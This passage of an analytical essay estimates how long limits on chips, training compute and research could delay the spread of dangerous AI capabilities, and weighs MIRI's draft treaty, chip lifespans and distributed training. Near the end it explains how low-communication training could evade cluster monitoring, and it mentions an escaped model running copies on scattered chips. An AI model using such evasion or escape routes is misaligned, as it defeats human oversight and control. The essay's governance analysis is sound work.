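- **Better designs.** Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip built for neural networks, was about 15 to 30 times as fast as a contemporary GPU without special circuits for AI, according to figures that Epoch AI cites. Another 15-fold gain would cut T by 1.8 years at 3x a year. But Nvidia has since added such circuits to its own chips, so a second jump of that size is less likely, and a foundry would still have to make the new design.
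- **Fuller use of existing chips.** Training runs often reach about 30 per cent of a chip's peak speed. Software that somehow reached 100 per cent would make every chip 3.3 times as productive and cut T by about ten months. No model could do this twice.
- **Lower prices.** Stronger competition could cut Nvidia's profits and make chips cheaper, but a model has no obvious way to bring that about.

These gains are useful, but each happens only once or has a low limit. To speed up hardware year after year, a model would need new machines, new factories and the cooperation of the companies that own them. Even if it could triple ln h, T would fall only to 3.0 years, compared with 1.9 if it tripled ln a. The claim therefore holds for any steady acceleration within a few years, though a single clever chip design could still shorten the denial period by a year or two.

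### Whether scarce compute slows algorithms

The formula treats *a* as independent of the controls. If researchers need compute to find better algorithms, denying it should lower *a* as well and make denial last longer than the formula predicts.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the strongest case for this. They study a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Their model of algorithmic progress comes from economics:

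rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth rate of E also halves ln a. In the worked case, this halving raises T from 4.6 to 7.3 years. If E stopped growing, ln a would shrink towards zero and T would approach 17 years.

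Whitfill and his co-authors then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. On those projections, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if the trend simply continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

These results depend on a strong assumption, stated in the paper, that experimental compute is the only input to research. In the main model, more or better AI researchers therefore can't speed up progress. The paper also assumes that time horizons double steadily, about every seven months, but in January 2026 METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The forecast is also for a slowdown at a leading company, whereas cutting off one country or group would not slow the research that everyone else publishes.

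Past discoveries suggest that developers denied large amounts of computing power could still make many algorithmic improvements. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each. About half would still have been possible if each developer had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The researchers who invented the transformer used a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and could be checked without training a model.

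If losing half the improvements halved ln a, T would again be 7.3 years. But the improvements were not equally valuable, and the transformer, which probably mattered most, is among the permitted ones. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, not failed attempts or later tests at full scale. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would have used them more carefully.

Limits on computing power may also slow research more in the future. The compute used for a typical improvement grew about 2.5x a year, and if that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A limit that would have left most research in the 2010s unaffected could then stop much of the research under way.

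The timing of a limit may matter more than its size. One forecaster ran the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, with compute growth stopping at two different dates. Without a stop, the simulation predicts that AI will be able to fully automate coding in 2030. Stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delays this to 2039, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031. The later stop has less effect because companies keep the chips they already have, and by 2029 they would have almost enough to automate coding. This explanation doesn't depend on the forecaster's own guesses, though the exact dates depend heavily on them.

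### The comparison with cryptography

Cheap computers have helped to end government control of a technology before. For about three decades after the Second World War, the US government had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography, partly because of secrecy and the cost of equipment. A US Navy Bombe, a machine for breaking German codes, cost $50,000 in 1943 (about $1 million today), and the mainframe computers that followed cost millions.

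Academic researchers developed and published the RSA algorithm in the late 1970s, but people couldn't use it widely until the early 1990s because personal computers were too slow to run it. The wait nearly bankrupted the company that sold it. Once ordinary computers were fast enough, encryption programs spread over the internet, and by about 2000 the government's efforts to restrict them had collapsed.

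RSA roughly fits the case of a = 1, because its users were mostly waiting for hardware, and they waited about thirteen years. Sun's workstations improved by 68 per cent a year in the late 1980s. At that rate, computing gets about 850 times cheaper in thirteen years, close to the thousandfold fall in the worked example.

An essay on the falling cost of powerful AI compares AI models to encryption programs. Both are expensive to design and almost free to copy, and both become available to more people as computers get cheaper. The main difference, according to the essay, is that losing control of encryption did little harm because encryption mostly protects its users, whereas AI could also help people make weapons.

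AI also differs from RSA in ways that affect how quickly it spreads. The computation that RSA needed stayed about the same, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so AI should spread faster. But RSA eventually ran on computers that people had bought for other reasons, while training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips from very few manufacturers. Strong encryption spread partly because hardware became cheaper, but also because banks and software companies wanted it and researchers fought the restrictions for two decades. AI has at least as many commercial supporters.

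The same essay estimates when a small company could train an AI with a professional scientist's expertise in biology. It uses Epoch AI's method, which is based on how much text an expert judge would have to read to tell a model's scientific writing from a person's. The more text the judge needs, the closer the model is to human skill. Extrapolating from known relationships between compute and prediction error, the essay estimates that training would take about 10³⁵ FLOP, billions of times as much as GPT-4's training run. It assumes that a dollar buys about 3x as much effective compute each year, with progress slowing around 2040. Then a leading company could afford the training run by the early 2030s, and by the end of that decade it would cost less than $10 million.

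The gap of roughly seven years fits the formula, since a cost of $10 billion that falls 3x a year reaches about $5 million in seven years. The $10 billion starting point is much less well supported. At Epoch's 2023 figure of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a training run of 10³⁵ FLOP would cost $2.5 × 10¹⁷, far more than the world economy produces in a year. The essay caps further gains at 250-fold for hardware and 10,000-fold for algorithms, which together would still leave the cost at $100 billion. A price below $10 million therefore requires either faster progress or a far smaller training run. The essay calls 10³⁵ an upper bound, since people learn to write scientific papers without reading billions of them.

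### Published forecasts

Few people have published an explicit estimate of how long denial would last, and the existing estimates range from months to decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether compute restrictions would be enough if current trends continue.

Barnett's estimate is near the short end. He thinks governments would probably have to restrict AI research, as well as compute, to hold back progress for more than a few months. Under the formula, the cost of a capability falls by half in six months at a rate of 3x a year, and about ninefold at 60x. So Barnett's figure is reasonable for a capability that costs slightly more than an actor can spend, but too short for one that costs a thousand times more.

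The debate over selling chips to China is mostly about how many years denial would delay it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that a blockade that delays China's chips by a few years might have made sense if superintelligence were close and only American companies had the hardware for it. If superintelligence is far away, the same delay achieves much less. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts having weaker models in the meantime. Neither figure accounts for algorithmic improvements that reduce the number of chips Chinese companies need each year.

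The longest periods come from people who also want to restrict research. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely, and MIRI wants the halt to be able to last for decades. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* suggests that nobody should own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. It also says that chip limits would not be enough, because AI won't always need enormous amounts of computing power. Eight H100s cost about $208,000, and setting B to that instead of $1 million adds only one year to the denial period at 3x.

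| What the estimate covers | Length | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint without limits on research | A few months | Barnett | Algorithms improve 3x to 60x a year |
| A chip blockade of China | A few years | Brookings | Only US companies have the best chips |
| Delay to month-long tasks if OpenAI's compute grows more slowly | 4 to 7 years | Whitfill and colleagues | Experiments limit research, and AI can't speed it up |
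| Delay to automated coding if compute stops growing | 9 years from a stop in 2027, 1 from a stop in 2029 | AI Futures Model | One forecaster's settings |
| China's catch-up in chip production | 10 years | *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* | China's own estimate is right |
| A worldwide halt | Decades if necessary | MIRI | Governments restrict research and inspect one another |

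MIRI's figure is more a design goal than a forecast. By the formula, keeping a thousandfold gap open for thirty years would require governments to hold the combined improvement in chips and algorithms to 26 per cent a year. Chips alone now improve faster than that, so even a perfectly enforced ban on algorithmic research would not be enough unless the treaty also slowed the chip industry or kept lowering its limit on computing power.

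Denial could also last much longer if the dangerous capability is much further away than most forecasters think. In half of the simulations in Epoch AI's 2023 model, the largest spender can afford to train a transformative AI by 2029, but in a tenth of them it can't do so before 2084. This wide range shows how much the estimate depends on P.

### Checking the formula against observed lags

Some models have already matched earlier ones using much less compute, and these cases can test the formula's predictions. Because they measure compute in operations, only a affects the predictions.

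| New model and the one it matched | Reduction in training compute | Actual lag | Predicted at 3x | Predicted at 6x | Predicted at 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4 | 10x | 15 months | 25 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen2.5-72B | 11x | 7.5 months | 26 months | 16 months | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B | 11x | 5 months | 26 months | 16 months | 7 months |

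At 3x a year, the formula predicts a lag that is too long in all three cases. But people discuss these pairs because the newer model did unusually well, so a typical lag is probably longer. Qwen3 also needed less training compute partly because it uses more compute for each answer.

Models that run on a gaming card provide another rough test. They trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months in 2025. If one copy of a leading model needed eight H100s, its hardware cost about 83 times as much as a $2,500 card. The formula then predicts a lag of 3 years at 3x and 1 year at 60x. Eight is a guess, because leading companies don't publish the number, but halving it would only shorten the 3-year prediction to 2.5 years. A rate of 3x therefore seems too slow for capabilities that already exist, at least as benchmarks measure them.

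A lag on benchmarks can overstate or understate the lag in dangerous capability. Small models often do better on tests than in use. Dangerous projects may also take many steps, in which case small differences in reliability compound. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred steps in a row 37 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. Two models with similar scores on a test of short questions could therefore differ greatly in their ability to complete such projects.

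The number of copies of a model that someone can run also matters. Benchmark scores don't reflect this number. Someone with a gaming card can run only one copy, while AI research seems to take a great many.

A weaker model can also be more dangerous than a stronger one if people can download it. A company that runs its best model on its own servers can refuse harmful requests and watch for misuse, but it can't do this with a model that people have downloaded. A capability that the company blocks in the leading model may therefore become dangerous only when an open model acquires it, or earlier if somebody steals the leading model's weights.

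Barnett points out that benchmarks miss important capabilities, and that nobody can yet translate a score into a level of risk. Nobody knows how much untracked hardware is too much either, or which score means that a model can improve itself without help. Governments may therefore not find out that the denial period has ended until afterward.

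## What could make denial last longer

Falling costs help developers who are ahead as well as those who are behind. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect means that more people can afford a given level of performance each year. Training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect means that a given budget buys a better model each year, so the largest spenders get better models too.

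Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on a model, a small company spends $1 million, and better chips and algorithms cut costs about 4.5-fold a year. After 4.6 years the small company can train the developer's original model. By then the developer's $1 billion buys a model that would cost $1 trillion today, so the developer is still ahead by a factor of 1,000. In practice the gap has tended to widen, because the largest developers have raised their budgets. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite an estimate that these developers doubled their spending on training every two years.

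### When a lead protects

A lead is most useful where defences improve along with the models. In computer security, a leading developer's model can find and repair flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the best models stopped improving, whoever had the most chips could run more copies of them and check more software. The lead is largest against individuals with little money and smallest against governments and big companies that can afford models close to the best.

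Some capabilities become dangerous at a fixed level and stay dangerous even when better models exist. Pilz, Heim and Brown doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. Specialised models may also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so a limit on large training runs would not affect a model of that size.

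A lead also helps little if nobody can control models above a certain level, since the leader's own model would then be part of the danger. Leads can also shrink when performance nears its ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending gains almost nothing and latecomers catch up. The gap could also narrow if the leading developers slowed down to make their models safer.

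Defences cost money, and developers may not build them unless someone pays. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown, some defences would also need permission to act inside sensitive networks or read private messages. Other defences don't depend on AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes a model's advice on pathogens harder to use.

A defence raises P, the cost of the dangerous capability in the formula for the denial period, because an attacker then needs a stronger model. In the standard example, where the cost of a capability has to fall from $1 billion to $1 million and algorithms improve 3x a year, denial lasts 4.6 years. If better defences doubled the cost of doing harm every year, denial would last 8.6 years. If they kept pace with falling costs, denial would never end. But improving defences this way requires somebody to keep building stronger models, which may be dangerous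 themselves.

### Limits set low from the start

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit everyone, including the leaders, to a level below the best models of 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would keep a register of every group of connected AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. These chips would have to be in declared buildings that inspectors can enter. Smaller groups could stay where they are, unmonitored.

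The agreement also limits the total operations in a training run. The two kinds of limit fit together, because 16 H100s take a very long time to reach the higher totals. At half of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they perform

16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 4 years

MIRI's own figure is two years, because it assumes 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 is twice as fast.

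| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s, 16-bit | Time on 16 H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 15 days | 7 days |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that existed before the agreement | Banned | 5 months | 2.4 months |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | 4 years | 2 years |

Existing models have a separate limit because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The coalition could not stop people from using these models, but it could try to stop them from making large improvements to them.

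MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how MIRI chose the thresholds. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late. Developers can calculate the number of training operations in advance, and inspectors can check it from outside. MIRI admits that nobody knows how many operations training a superintelligence would take, so it set the ban slightly below the training compute of good models that seemed safe, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run at the ban threshold would cost about $1 million. The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

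Setting the limit low also leaves room for algorithmic progress before the agreement starts. MIRI imagines a wait of one or two years. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a model as good as one that takes 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today.

If a limit is set in operations, only algorithmic progress shortens the denial period. If algorithms improve 3x a year, each tenfold reduction in the limit adds 2.1 years. For a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would deny it for 2.1 years, and MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would deny it for 6.3 years.

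Existing laws have higher limits. The European Union requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California requires transparency and incident reports from developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Neither law bans training above its limit.

### Too low, or impossible to enforce

One reader of MIRI's explanation warned that governments would reject limits so far below the ones they had just adopted. Another objection is that the cluster limit is stricter than necessary. Repeating GPT-4's training run on 16 H100s would take about 84 years, and GPT-4 has not caused a catastrophe. MIRI answers such objections by saying that nobody knows where the danger starts, and that the same cluster will be able to train much better models if algorithms keep improving.

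The opposite criticism is more serious. Another commenter thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. One H100 could perform that many operations in just over a day. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter wanted a plan that doesn't depend on one.

Even the proposed limit of sixteen H100s may be too low to enforce. MIRI expects intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and probably those with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and thinks that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a well-funded university laboratory has about that many. MIRI concedes that a limit of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It still defends the limit, partly because an illegal run would have to continue for two years without a whistleblower, a suspicious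 supplier or an inspector noticing.

A low cluster limit reduces B, the amount an actor can spend before somebody stops it. But lowering B from $1 million to $500,000 extends denial by less than half a year in the standard example. The limit on operations extends it more, as long as inspectors can tell what registered chips are doing.

The agreement also assumes that no dangerous model exists yet. MIRI wrote that if one did, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires closer monitoring. In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic rated Claude as leading about a quarter of the company's AI research, so the assumption is now much weaker.

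### Changing the limits

Because limits on training have to fall over time, the agreement gives officials a quick way to lower them. In an emergency, the director of its technical body could immediately change the limits on operations or cluster size. To last longer than thirty days, the change would need approval from the council that runs the agreement, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The technical body would also test new models to see whether the limits were still low enough, and a conference would review the whole agreement every three years.

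Thirty days compares well with the 180 days that Congress imposed on changes to computer export limits in 1997. But either government could veto a lower limit, and both would have reasons to. In the 1990s officials mostly raised limits, which pleased manufacturers, whereas each revision under this agreement would outlaw some training runs or clusters that had been legal the day before.

Without restrictions on research, the cluster limit would soon have to cover ordinary computers. If algorithms improved 3x a year and the limit were lowered to match, it would fall in three years from 16 H100s to 0.6 of an H100, which is less than two RTX 5090 gaming cards. MIRI doubts that governments could monitor consumer computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

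### Restricting research

The agreement therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training outside monitored buildings, better AI chips, and better ways of making them. Officials would either ban a project or allow it under supervision. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only approved techniques. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal unless it also made AI more capable in general.

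Limits on compute alone would not stop this research, since about half of the past improvements that Barnett reviewed would have been possible with eight H100s. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. An invention of that size would shorten the denial period by nearly two years at once, and officials might have no warning.

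Restricting research could lower a, the rate of algorithmic progress. If a fell from 3x to about 1.7x a year, which halves ln a, the standard denial period would grow to 7.3 years. Secrecy already lowers a for outsiders, though people who change employers take some of the knowledge with them. OpenAI published GPT-2's design in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

Whether governments could enforce such a ban is uncertain. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this research, few enough for officials to interview them, track where they work and place auditors in certain organisations. MIRI also thinks that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so ending funding and publication would stop many of them without spying.

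The precedents for restricting research are mixed. Biologists agreed in 1975 to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and after the Cold War an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Since 1946, American law has treated some knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone discovers it. But nobody knows whether that rule is constitutional when it applies to private citizens, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question. MIRI also cites the American restrictions on cryptography, which had collapsed by about 2000. As MIRI notes, these precedents show that governments can adopt such rules, but they don't show that the rules work.

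AI research has more commercial value than most of these fields had, and it may soon not need many people. MIRI acknowledges that verification would be harder if many people had AI systems that could do the research themselves. A ban on more efficient methods would also place a heavy burden on everyone else. It would keep useful models expensive, and officials would have to monitor people who had done nothing wrong and decide which ideas they may publish.

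### If chip production stopped

Governments could also slow h, the yearly growth in chip price-performance. The agreement allows chip production but requires inspectors to follow new AI chips from the factory to a registered building, stops production wherever they cannot do so, and lets the council cap the number of chips made each year. MIRI mentions a complete halt to production as an alternative if tracking proves impossible.

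A halt that kept chips at today's prices would extend the standard denial period to 6.3 years. The period would be longer still if the remaining chips wore out and became more expensive. MIRI relies on chips wearing out in countries outside the agreement, whose stock it expects to shrink gradually because the coalition would sell them no replacements.

Many published chip lifespans measure when owners replace a chip, which may be long before it breaks. Experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) said AI chips last 18 months to three years in training, then several more years in lighter work. Epoch AI defines a chip's "frontier lifespan" as the time from its release to the last top-ten model trained on it. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that H100s were losing their economic value, because rents had fallen 70 per cent from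 their peak to little more than the cost of running the chips.

H100 rental prices rose in 2026, when new chips were scarce. After a halt, there would be no newer chips to buy, so owners would have a strong reason to keep their old ones until they failed.

Physical failure is slower, though the evidence is poor. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 148 GPU failures and 72 memory failures among 16,384 H100s in 54 days. Tom's Hardware converts this to about 9 per cent of GPUs a year. But Meta counted interruptions to training, and a chip that causes one may work again after a restart or repair. An unnamed Google architect, quoted in the same article, said data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports one failure every 56.6 hours, at best, for a cluster of 3,000 GPUs, which comes to about 5 per cent of the GPUs a year.

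The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average time to failure of 2.8 years from this record and assumes a failure rate of 0.3 a year, at which only about 40 per cent of the GPUs would survive three years. But in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the blogger Sean Goedecke points out that over 95 per cent of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled section survived that long. After six years, between 60 and more than 90 per cent of Titan's GPUs still worked, depending on their position.

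Cooling explains part of the difference. The 2.8-year average may also leave out GPUs that were still working at the end, which would make it far too short. Goedecke found no sign that Summit, Titan's successor, had to replace its 27,000 GPUs between 2018 and 2024.

| Basis | Loss per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan's best-placed GPUs | 2% | 90% | 82% |
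| Meta's H100s | 9% | 62% | 39% |
| *GATE* | 26% | 22% | 5% |

These figures assume a constant failure rate, although old chips probably fail more often. Newer chips may also be less durable than Titan's. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on its predecessor, the A100. But owners who couldn't buy replacements would probably cool their chips better and run them more gently. A loss of 5 to 10 per cent a year seems reasonable, so half the stock would be gone after roughly 7 to 14 years.

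Chips age far too slowly to offset better algorithms. If 9 per cent were lost each year, 62 per cent would be left after five years, but a given capability would need only 1/243 of the operations. The remaining chips could therefore do about 150 times as much useful training as the whole stock can today. If chip prices rose as fast as the stock shrank, ageing would add about seven months to the 6.3 years.

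A halt would also be extremely expensive. Nvidia alone had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to October 2026. The world would also lose any benefits the new chips might have brought to medicine, science and business. Destroying existing chips and dismantling the factories would achieve more than a halt. MIRI thinks a country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needs to develop superintelligence, giving others time to intervene. MIRI prefers monitoring because it expects tracking to work and doesn't want to give up the benefits of existing AI.

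### Chips already sold

Monitoring new chips does nothing about the ones people already own. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that buyers acquired the equivalent of four to five million H100s in the last quarter of 2025 alone. If 1 per cent of those went unregistered, that would be the equivalent of at least 40,000 H100s. That many could repeat GPT-4's training run in about 12 days if they ran in one place at half of peak speed.

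MIRI argues that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. The agreement gives governments 120 days to find and register all clusters above the limit, using sales records, electricity data, interviews with data-centre technicians and police investigations. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had seen it destroyed. Some chips would be hard to trace because they have already passed through smugglers. Fortune (2025) expected the black market to keep supplying China, and described networks that pool idle chips in homes, offices and universities.

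Scattered chips used to be poorly suited to training, because chips normally share their results after every step, which requires very fast links. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces that need by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares the link speeds needed to keep chips in two data centres busy 90 per cent of the time, for a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps. The ordinary method needs 183 gigabits per second and the new one needs 3.

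*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion parameters, trained across four regions of the United States, that did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. *DiLoCoX* (2025) extended low-communication training to models with more than 100 billion parameters, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that such methods become more effective as models grow. Companies want these methods for ordinary reasons, such as using several data centres at once and continuing to train when one fails.

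The methods raise B because a group can buy more hardware before it needs a conspicuous building. If the methods let a group spend ten times as much unnoticed, the standard denial period would fall from 4.6 years to 3.1. They could also defeat one of MIRI's ideas for monitoring registered chips, which is to connect them with slow cables so that the chips can run models but not train them. Rahman concludes that governments can't rely on spotting large clusters, and recommends tracking chips, examining company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers as well.

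An escaped model has less need of these methods. Its copies can work on separate tasks without fast links between them, so scattered chips work well for it until it tries to train a successor.

### Combining the measures

The measures add more time together than separately. The standard example shows how much more, if chips wear out at 0 to 9 per cent a year after a halt.

| Measure | Term changed | Denial period | Main cost |
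|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.6 years | |
| Defences double the cost of doing harm each year | P | 8.6 years | Leaders keep building stronger models |
| Inspectors notice spending of $100,000 instead of $1 million | B | 6.2 years | Many more small sites to watch |
| Chip production stops | h | 6.3 to 6.9 years | Lost sales and lost uses of new chips |
| Research restrictions halve ln a | a | 7.3 years | Censorship and surveillance of researchers |
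| Chip production stops and research slows | h and a | 12.6 to 15.2 years | The costs of both |

If chip prices stay level after production halts, the halt by itself makes denial last 1.7 years longer and slowing research adds 2.7 years, but doing both adds 8. Rapid improvement in algorithms makes up for a lack of new chips, but when research slows, cheaper chips account for much more of the remaining progress, so halting production matters more. A government that halted chip production but left research alone would therefore pay nearly the whole economic cost for a small part of the benefit.

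Defences are harder to combine with the other measures. They depend on leaders continuing to improve their models, but a low limit on training stops the leaders too and lets everyone else catch up. A coalition could still use existing models to repair software and fund defences that don't need better AI, such as DNA screening. But it would give up most of the performance effect to slow the access effect. That is worthwhile if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, but not if a strong defender could have contained the danger.
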